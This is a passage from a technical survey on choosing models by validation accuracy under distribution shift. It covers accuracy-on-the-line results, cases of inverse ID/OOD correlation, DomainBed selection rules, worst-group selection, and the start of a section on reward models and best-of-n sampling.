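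Stopping training early may not make a model more robust to shift. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) followed a ResNet-18 during training on data in which the link between a colour and the label changed under shift. Within the first few hundred steps, the network reached 95% ID accuracy and 20% OOD accuracy. OOD accuracy later recovered a little but stayed below 50%. The network learned the colour shortcut first, so no early checkpoint was robust to the shift.

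### The case for a positive correlation

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset whose designers deliberately built in the reversal. On most of the natural shifts measured so far, ID and OOD accuracy rise together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They used a probit scale on both axes, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. In many of the plots, the points fell almost perfectly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

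| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
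| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the choices that matter in model selection did not change the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Models stayed on the same line when Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, and when they scored networks after every epoch (R² = 0.99 in both cases). If this held everywhere, a developer could choose a model by ID accuracy and hardly worry about shift, because the model with the best ID accuracy would nearly always be close to the best OOD.

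Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the lines are straight. Let each input be a vector of d numbers from a normal distribution, centred on v for one class and on −v for the other, with standard deviation s in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector w of length one has ID accuracy Φ( w·v / s ). Now let the shift move the centre from v to a·v + b·u, where u is a random direction, and multiply the noise by c. Substituting these into the expression for accuracy gives

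Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (a / c) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + ( b / (c · s) ) · (w·u)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d, leaving a line with slope a/c. With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, a model with 95% ID accuracy scores about 87.5% OOD, and one with 90% scores about 81.5%. Both models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

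The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. Spurious features violate this assumption because training puts weight on a feature that predicts the label, and a shift that reverses the feature moves the data along that same direction. The term w·u is then large and negative for the models that rely on the feature most. Miller and colleagues similarly note that an adversary who knows the models can choose a shift that destroys the linear trend.

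They also found natural exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay, a common form of regularisation, also seemed to change the relation. Language models are all pretrained, so the wildlife results are probably closer to the alignment case than the close linear fit on CIFAR-10.

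In *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned over 31,000 pretrained networks from nine architectures, using 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy tended to increase together, but the relation depended largely on the dataset. They saw no case in which more accurate models were less robust, and they advised practitioners who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on reducing ID error.

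Even when R² is near one across a large collection of models, ρ can be much lower across a developer's shortlist. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, whereas a developer usually compares strong models with each other. If a line has an R² of 0.99 and the shortlist spans a tenth of the original range of ID scores, with the same scatter around the line, the variation that the line explains falls a hundredfold. R² is then about 0.5 and ρ about 0.7. For a shortlist that spans a fiftieth of the range, ρ is only about 0.2. This helps reconcile the near-perfect lines across thousands of models with the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found among models that differed only in seed.

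### Where the correlation turns negative

When accuracy under shift rises linearly with validation accuracy, comparing candidates over a narrower range can bring ρ close to zero, but it can't make ρ negative. A negative ρ requires candidates that differ in how much they rely on a feature that the shift makes misleading. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases, starting with the Camelyon17 dataset.

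Teney and colleagues started with ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, that the creators of the benchmark version of Camelyon17 had pretrained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each copy and retrained that layer with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models. For nearly every copy, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes varied. The retraining seed made little difference.

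The ID accuracies of these models were similar, so for some copies the pattern was visible only in enlarged plots. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time with an extra penalty that pushed them to use different image features. Among these models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell.

The second result shows that the same architecture can yield models with lower validation scores and better OOD accuracy. It is more striking than the first result but less relevant to an ordinary search, because developers do not normally train models to differ from each other, and Teney and colleagues set the strength of the penalty to produce a wide spread of ID accuracies. The first result concerns when to stop training, a choice developers make all the time. On CIFAR-10, longer training had moved models up the line, raising both ID and OOD accuracy. On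 Camelyon17, changing the number of passes raised one and lowered the other, so there is no general rule about what an extra pass does.

The trade-off appeared to some degree on four of the five other datasets they tried. One was waterbirds, which contains pictures of two classes of birds on two types of background. Each class usually appears on one type of background in the training data and on the other in the test data. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. Choosing the stopping point by ID accuracy gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing it by worst-group accuracy, and methods with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower worst-group accuracy. A small language model that sorted scientific abstracts into 172 categories showed a similar conflict when the test abstracts came from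 a different period.

The results on the remaining datasets were less clear-cut. In toxicity classification of online comments, the trade-off was pronounced when Teney and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, but minimal when they trained only a linear classifier on frozen features. In school yearbook portraits from different decades, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. In hospital readmission records, the correlation was mostly positive throughout. Teney and colleagues had picked the five datasets from the literature without knowing which pattern each would show, so finding a trade-off in four of them is more informative than a list of hand-picked failures would be, although some of the four effects are small.

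### A linear model of the conflict

Teney and colleagues also prove that the conflict can arise in linear regression. A version with one stable feature x and one spurious feature z is enough to see how. Let the target be y = x + e, where e is noise, and let z be a noisy copy of the target:

z = y + α · n

The term n is additional noise, and α sets how noisy the copy is. Only α differs between the training data and the shifted data. The variables x, e and n each have a variance of one, and α is 0.5 in training.

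A model that ignores z predicts x, and its mean squared error is 1 on both distributions. The model with the lowest ID mean squared error predicts x + 0.8 · (z − x). Its residual is 0.2e − 0.8αn, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64α². This is 0.20 in distribution, so validation strongly favours the model that uses z. If α rises to 3 under the shift, that model's mean squared error is 5.80, nearly six times that of the model that ignores z.

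The spurious feature in this example still rises and falls with the target after the shift, but less reliably, and the harm comes from a model relying on it as much as before. As in Colored MNIST, the ranking changes only past a threshold, here about α = 1.22. At α = 1, the model that uses z has an error of 0.68 and remains the better choice, even though the feature has become twice as noisy. Teney and colleagues' theorem also requires a large enough change in α.

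### Did earlier studies look at too few kinds of model?

Wenzel and colleagues' scatter plots fall into four patterns. Teney and colleagues add a fifth, the falling line, where accuracy under shift decreases as validation accuracy increases. The last column of the table follows from the ρσm(N) formula.

| Scatter plot of OOD against ID accuracy | Explanation by Teney and colleagues | Effect of choosing by ID score |
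|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Helps |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | Leaves OOD accuracy to chance |
| Horizontal line at low OOD accuracy | Shift so severe that nothing transfers | Makes almost no difference |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task | Unpredictable |
| Falling line | Misspecification | Harms |

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the falling line because they sampled too narrow a set of models. Those studies varied the architecture, which often changes a model's behaviour less than expected, and tended to train every model for a fixed time. Some also kept only the checkpoint with the best ID score from each run, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off. To show the problem, Teney and colleagues replotted their own Camelyon17 results, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and putting all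 ten pretrained copies in one plot. A vertical line replaced the falling trends.

This is a good explanation of how a real trade-off could go unnoticed. But both plots describe the same models accurately, and which one matters depends on what the developer is choosing between. The ID score is uninformative for comparing ten copies trained for the same fixed time, because they lie on the vertical line. If the developer is instead comparing stopping points within one copy, the score is misleading, because those points lie on a falling line, where accuracy under shift drops as the ID score rises.

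A falling line shows a conflict between ID accuracy and robustness only among the models that a given pipeline produces, and a better pipeline can improve both. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat their models on both measures by building in extra knowledge of the task.

### Are the benchmarks too easy?

The rising lines may also reflect the choice of benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They then audited the leading OOD datasets and found that most still display it. They call such benchmarks misspecified, by which they mean that the benchmark is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious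 features. (Teney and colleagues use the word for a conflict between the training objective and the OOD goal.)

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the worry with a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images in its training data showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can learn to rely on the tube, as the skin-lesion network relied on surgical ink. If a second hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, they would count as OOD, but the model would still do well on them. Validation accuracy would then appear to track accuracy under shift, even though the model still relied on the tube.

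Accepting only benchmarks on which accuracy on the line fails makes sense for comparing methods that are supposed to resist spurious features. But it would be circular to use those benchmarks to estimate how often accuracy on the line fails. For a developer who wants to know whether ID selection will do harm, ordinary shifts between cameras, regions and years are relevant evidence, and ID selection works on many of them.

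In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks on which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of those examples on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. They chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, so that the result would not just reflect chance errors of particular models.

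For chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over all images. On a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. In a set of wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, or 16%. The subsets found with a negative correlation were smaller in other datasets. In PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise sketches, they contained only about 6 to 8% of the images.

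The procedure searches for the subset with the most negative correlation, so the size of these correlations is a poor guide to a typical group of inputs. Two checks suggest that the subsets are more than an artefact. The examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the procedure was not just collecting hard images. The correlation on the X-rays was also still negative, though weaker, when the models used to choose the subset and those used to test it came from different architecture families.

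A developer who cares about average accuracy at the new hospital should still choose by ID accuracy, since the overall correlation is strongly positive, but that choice may not be good for a particular group of patients. Alignment is often closer to caring about one group, because requests that could lead to serious harm may be a small share of what users send. A model's average performance on new inputs could improve while its behaviour on those requests gets worse.

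### What decides the sign of ρ

The evidence fits together better once the candidates can differ in two ways. Suppose that each has a level of general skill g and a degree of reliance r on a spurious feature, both with a variance of one and uncorrelated with each other. Skill raises both scores. Reliance raises the ID score and lowers the OOD score. Leaving out constants,

X = A · g + B · r

Y = A′ · g − B′ · r

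and the covariance of the two scores is A·A′ − B·B′. So ρ is negative when differences in reliance outweigh differences in skill.

Suppose that a typical difference in skill changes both scores by five points, while a typical increase in reliance raises the ID score by one point and lowers the OOD score by three. Then ρ is about 0.74. If removing the weak candidates reduces the effect of skill to one point on both scores and reliance varies as before, the correlation becomes −0.45, although neither the shift nor the spurious feature has changed. This would explain why Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy among models of very unequal quality, while Teney and colleagues found that it fell among models that shared all but their last layer.

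Candidates for a fine-tuned language model usually share a pretrained model and most of their training data, so they may differ little in skill. Small differences in skill make a negative ρ possible, but not likely on their own. The 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned were also a narrow pool, yet none of the stress tests showed a clearly negative correlation. For ρ to be negative, candidates must also differ in how much they rely on a misleading feature, and that reliance must affect the ID score.

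How much reliance on a spurious feature lowers OOD accuracy, B′ in the formula, depends on the kind of shift. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) distinguishes shifts in which a spurious feature becomes less prevalent, goes missing or becomes anticorrelated with the label. The third kind is the most likely to produce a negative ρ, because an anticorrelated feature misleads the model, while a missing one mostly just stops helping it. The size of the shift alone seems a poor guide to which of the five patterns will appear, although Teney and colleagues suggest ordering them that way in what they call an informal ordering. Artificial fog changes every pixel of an image, yet ID and OOD accuracy still fell almost perfectly on a line. Swapping red and green on a digit was enough to reverse the ranking of models.

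*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training labels, together with nuisance features that carry no useful information about the label, can also be enough to make the correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy under shift negative. Human preference labels are noisy, and responses have many features, such as formatting, that may be irrelevant to their quality. These conditions could therefore arise in preference training, though the formal result covers only linear classifiers.

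The sign of the correlation between validation performance and performance under shift may also depend on whether a developer selects by validation loss or by accuracy, even on the same checkpoints. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the correct output, across one model's checkpoints. In distribution, perplexity fell as the model's classification score rose (r = −0.94). Under shift, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities, because later checkpoints could be confidently wrong on some inputs while getting as many right as before.

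ID data alone can't show whether validation accuracy tracks or opposes accuracy under shift. In Colored MNIST, the training images and validation scores are the same whether colour will agree with the test labels 80% of the time or 10%, but ID selection works in the first case and fails badly in the second. Developers need some shifted data to estimate ρ, and a short list of candidates gives only a rough estimate. With 20 independent candidates and an observed correlation of −0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to −0.07. That is enough to detect a strong negative correlation, but a correlation of −0.2 would be indistinguishable from zero.

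## What domain generalization benchmarks show about selection rules

Estimating ρ requires shifted data, and researchers in domain generalization have plenty of it. They train models on data from several sources (domains) and test them on a domain that was absent from training. In 2020, many papers in the field did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so readers could not rule out that the test data had influenced the choice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete, and introduced DomainBed, a testbed that compares algorithms under the same selection rules.

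### DomainBed and its three rules

All the DomainBed numbers here come from the July 2020 version of the paper, which covers nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain altered handwritten digits. The other five contain ordinary pictures. For example, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The baseline algorithm is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data from all training domains. The other eight algorithms change the training, mostly to make the model rely on what the domains have in common.

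Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain in turn as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, using 80% of each training domain for training and the rest for selection. They ran the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so their error bars include random variation in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks and chose among them using three rules.

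Training-domain validation pools held-out examples from all training domains and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is ID validation, and it assumes test examples follow a similar distribution to the training examples.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model for each training domain, leaving that domain out and then scoring the model on it. The hyperparameter setting with the best average score wins, and the developer retrains with it on all the training domains. The rule assumes that training and test domains come from one larger population of domains, so that success on one unseen domain predicts success on another. (The same name also describes the usual test procedure, in which each domain takes a turn as the test domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests models that way but selects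 them by training-domain validation, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts.)

Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain. It requires test-domain data that a developer would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. They also applied it only to the final checkpoint of each run, so its scores can be too low as well as too high and are not a strict upper bound.

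The table gives accuracy in per cent. IRM is invariant risk minimization, one of the eight alternatives to ERM. The third column is the plain average over the other six datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM, all seven datasets | ERM, without Colored MNIST | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
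| Oracle | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

For ERM, oracle selection on the test domain raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on average over ID validation. About half of that gain came from Colored MNIST and most of the rest from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. On the other five datasets, the oracle gained at most 1.4 points, and on Office-Home it did slightly worse than ID validation. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that OOD accuracy rises roughly linearly with ID accuracy on most natural shifts.

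Some of the oracle's gain also comes from fitting the choice to a single test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this on NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds. On three of its domains, the oracle beat ID selection by 1.26 points when it chose separately for each domain, but by only 0.72 points when it made one choice for all three. A developer who releases one model for many uses also has to make one choice for all of them.

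### How the rule changes the winner

IRM penalises a model if the best final classifier for its features differs between training domains, so in Colored MNIST it should favour shape over colour. IRM scores about the same as ERM under training-domain validation, but leads by almost 12 points under oracle selection.

These scores are averages over three held-out domains, and nearly all of the difference comes from one of them. Under training-domain validation, IRM scores 72.0% and 73.2% on the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label, and 10.1% on the domain where it usually disagrees. Under oracle selection, the scores are 72.7%, 72.8% and 65.2%. The random search had therefore produced models that relied mainly on shape, but ID validation did not select them, as the earlier calculation with the colour and shape rules predicts.

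A selection rule can only choose among the models training has produced. On the domain with reversed colours, oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to only 30.0%, because none of the available ERM candidates relied on shape to the same degree. To do better, ERM would need a change in training as well as a better selection rule.

The choice of rule also affects the overall ranking. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM comes eighth of nine under training-domain validation and second under oracle selection. Under any single rule, no algorithm beats ERM by more than about a point. But if a paper compared IRM under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation, IRM's apparent gain would come largely from the selection rule. Researchers still use different rules for different datasets. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*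 (2025), for example, reports using test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and training-domain validation for Office-Home.

### Why leaving out a domain did worse

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than ID validation for all nine algorithms, by 2.1 to 5.2 points on average, even though it seems closer to what a developer wants because it scores every candidate setting on a domain the model has not seen. For ERM, about four fifths of the gap came from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, leave-one-domain-out still did worse, but by only 0.8 points.

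The Colored MNIST result probably arose because the rule left too few training domains. Suppose the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. In the other two, colour agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time, or 45% overall, so it is nearly useless for prediction. Ordinary training therefore learns shape, ID validation favours models that use it, and ERM scores 72.7%.

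Leave-one-domain-out validation instead trains on one of these two domains and validates on the other. A model trained on the 80% domain learns to follow colour, which scores 10% on the other domain. A model trained on the 10% domain learns to predict the opposite of what colour suggests, which scores 20% on the other. A setting that trains well therefore averages about 15%, while one that learns nothing averages 50% by guessing, so the rule selects the one that learns nothing. This is an inference from how the dataset works, but the results fit it. On the two domains where colour usually agrees with the label, ERM scored 46.0% and 46.6% under this rule, and IRM scored 49.3% and 49.5%.

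IRM works by comparing training domains, so it has nothing to compare when there is only one. The rule then chooses settings for a learning problem that differs from the final model's.

When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, the rule fails for the same reason as ID validation. Colour is a more reliable predictor than shape in both remaining domains, so holding out either one shifts the validation data without exposing the shortcut.

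Retraining may also have hurt accuracy, because the developer releases the retrained model without scoring it. Rotated MNIST has six domains, so leaving one out removes little data. Yet the average accuracy of one algorithm, DANN, fell from 97.9% under ID validation to 89.1%, and for one test angle it was 78.1% with a standard error of 16.5 points. DANN trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. Some of the retrained models may have failed, and the rule has no check after retraining that would have caught them.

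Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested leave-one-domain-out selection under more favorable conditions. For each task, ID validation first cut 64 hyperparameter settings to the best 16. The rule then chose the setting with the highest score, defined as average accuracy on left-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains. Zaveri developed this rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on Terra Incognita and on SVIRO, a ten-domain dataset of car interiors.

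Across the 14 test domains, the new rule beat plain ID validation by 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences ranging from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7. The interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good, but the result doesn't justify the extra training, which is three more models per setting on Terra Incognita and nine more on SVIRO.

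Zaveri retrained the winner under both rules, so retraining alone can't explain why the new rule did no better. A shortage of training domains is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on SVIRO each model used for scoring was still trained on eight of the nine available domains, yet the new rule lost on seven of the ten test domains. Either the differences among the training domains were a poor guide to the test domain, or a better choice among the candidates would have gained little.

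These results suggest that a shifted validation set isn't always better than an in-distribution one. The score on shifted data may not track performance on the inputs the model will receive, and in Colored MNIST, using shifted data led to a worse choice of model.

*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests a selection rule that keeps all the domains in training. The rule scores each candidate model by its validation loss plus a penalty for how much the domains differ in the model's internal features. It chose better models for seven of twelve algorithms on PACS and eight of twelve on VLCS, but average accuracy fell by about 0.4 points on PACS and rose by only about 0.5 points on VLCS. On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, the best accuracy was 15.6%, far below the 75% that shape alone would give.

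### Scoring by the worst group

A developer who knows which kinds of input are at risk can keep the ID validation data and change the score used to select a model. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this change on two image datasets and two text datasets in which some groups are rare. They ran seven training methods with 50 hyperparameter settings each, and chose the setting and stopping point twice, once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy on it.

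Selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the training method. For ERM, it fell from 73.5% to 57.9%. For the best method, which uses group labels during training to reduce the loss of the worst-off group, it fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM with worst-group selection therefore beat the best method with average selection by about eight points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

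CelebA, one of the four datasets, shows why average accuracy is a poor guide for selecting a model. The task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is blond, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. On validation data with the same proportions, a model that got every blond man wrong would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, so a small improvement on the other groups would be enough for it to be selected.

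Worst-group selection normally requires group labels in the validation set. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, looked for a substitute in a study of 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 models. One candidate was worst-class accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the class it predicts least accurately and requires no group labels. They used each rule to decide when to stop training, and compared the result with an oracle that picked the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy.

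| Rule for choosing the stopping point | Average loss against the oracle, six datasets | Loss on CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Loss on MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy averaged equally over classes | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Worst-class accuracy probably works because rare groups often belong to rare classes. In CelebA, for example, blond men are a rare group, and blond people are a rare class. The method should help less when all the classes are the same size, as in MultiNLI, which is not among the six datasets behind these averages. Entailments whose second sentence contains a negation make up less than 1% of MultiNLI's training examples, but entailment is as common as each of the other two classes.

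*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) describes a substitute that does not depend on class sizes. The developer trains a deliberately biased classifier, sorts the validation examples by true label and the biased classifier's prediction, and scores each candidate separately on every combination. If the biased classifier relies on a shortcut, its mistakes mark the examples where the shortcut fails, and a candidate that relies on the same shortcut will score badly on them.

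Worst-group selection has produced much larger gains than leave-one-domain-out, but on an easier problem. The groups are already present in the training and validation data, and the shift only changes how common they are. Yang and colleagues found that when the test data contained groups absent from training, none of the specialised algorithms consistently improved on ERM. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. For example, a diagnostic model may find more of the sick patients in every group by raising more false alarms.

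### A validation domain reserved for selection

A developer can set aside one extra domain and use it only for selection, instead of holding out each training domain in turn. The model they score is then the one they release. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with ID validation for eight algorithms.

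One task was to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of records. The researchers trained models on patients from three regions of the United States, selected models using patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and tested on patients from the South. The other two tasks used chest X-rays, one to detect pneumonia and the other to detect eight conditions at once. For these, they trained on two collections, selected on a third and tested on one from outside the United States. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

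On the real data, validating on the extra domain did not improve on ID validation. With ERM, the extra domain gave an AUROC of 0.871 for mortality, against 0.879 for ID validation, 0.845 against 0.862 for the eight X-ray conditions, and 0.697 against 0.718 for pneumonia. Across all algorithms and tasks, the extra domain gave the lower score in 19 of 24 comparisons, though most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The mortality task was a weak test, because models trained on the other regions did at least as well in the South as a model trained there. The X-ray collections did differ, and ID validation still gave higher scores with ERM.

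The researchers then created their own shift by adding a spurious feature to the mortality records, a copy of the outcome with errors. In the most extreme version, the error rate was 0%, 10% and 20% in the three training regions, 50% in the extra domain used for selection and 90% in the test region. ERM scored 0.305 with ID validation, far worse than chance, and 0.678 with selection on the extra domain. A model that never saw the feature scored about 0.87. When the training error rates averaged 30%, the two selection rules scored almost the same, at 0.694 and 0.697.

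Zhang and colleagues expected the large gain because they built the selection domain to lie between the training and test domains. The selection domain did not have to reproduce the reversal in the test region, because at an error rate of 50% the feature is pure noise, which lowers the score of any model that relies on it. Random colours would do the same in Colored MNIST, where the colour rule would score 50% and the shape rule 75%. A developer who can name the suspect feature can therefore build a useful validation set without knowing how the feature will behave after release. Data from a new hospital or region may not have the same effect, because the feature may still predict the label there.

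### Has pretraining made the benchmarks too easy?

Training-domain validation is still a common default. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, describes it as the usual choice in that field, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it on DomainBed. Much of the newer debate is about whether the test domains are really unfamiliar, since the networks have usually been pretrained on large image collections.

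Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuning all of a network pretrained on ImageNet with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%), so learning more from the training domains did not help. On PACS, the two methods were about level on photographs, but on sketches, which look least like ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 77.1% and last-layer training 45.9%. With a network pretrained without labels, full fine-tuning was more accurate on Office-Home too (57.3% against 43.4%). Much of the accuracy on photograph-like domains therefore seems to come from pretraining on labelled images.

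The concern is greater for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet by their measure, the less the fine-tuning helped (r = −0.76). They also trained CLIP to forget the kinds of picture in DomainNet. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but its average on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. Some of the drop on sketches therefore came from general damage to the model, so the experiment only approximates a model that never saw such pictures.

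Newer test data may not solve the problem. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) evaluated forecasting models on data recorded after they had all been built, and found evidence that familiarity from pretraining still helped. The same problem arises for language models, because their pretraining covers so much text that a prompt absent from the fine-tuning data may still resemble the pretraining data.

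Easy benchmarks also make selection rules look less important than they are. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a pretrained network is so close to its ceiling on PACS photographs that the training objective hardly matters there. If all the candidate models do well, the selection rule can hardly matter either. The small difference between ID and oracle selection on DomainBed's ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence about shifts that pretraining does not cover.

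Such shifts can still cause large losses. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, studied time series before large pretrained models for them existed. On six real classification datasets, ERM lost between 5 and 33 points of accuracy out of distribution. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and selected them by training-domain validation. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, ERM averaged 69.9% and the best specialised method 78.2%, while a model trained on the test condition itself reached 99.9%. Dong and colleagues call this last model an oracle, but DomainBed's oracle uses the test domain only for selection. Better training and better selection could both help close the 30-point gap between ERM and the model trained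 on the test condition, and the experiment does not show how much a different selection rule would close.

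## Reward models: validation accuracy and ensembles

A reward model faces distribution shift even if users' prompts stay the same, because developers use its scores to change the policy's responses. This shift is worse than a random one because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the responses that users see follow a new distribution. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most

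log n − (n − 1)/n

a bound that Eisenstein and colleagues take from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. To derive it, place every possible response on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the share of the policy's responses that score lower. A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at position u with density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all lie below u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under the new distribution:

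∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, and for n = 64 it is 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.175. The true divergence is smaller if the policy often gives the same answer, and it is zero for any n if the policy always does.

The formula does not include the reward model's accuracy, so a reward model whose scores are unrelated to quality moves the distribution as far as a perfect one, but without improving the responses. Best-of-n sampling is still a mild form of optimisation, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it moved the policy much further in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

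### What validation accuracy predicts

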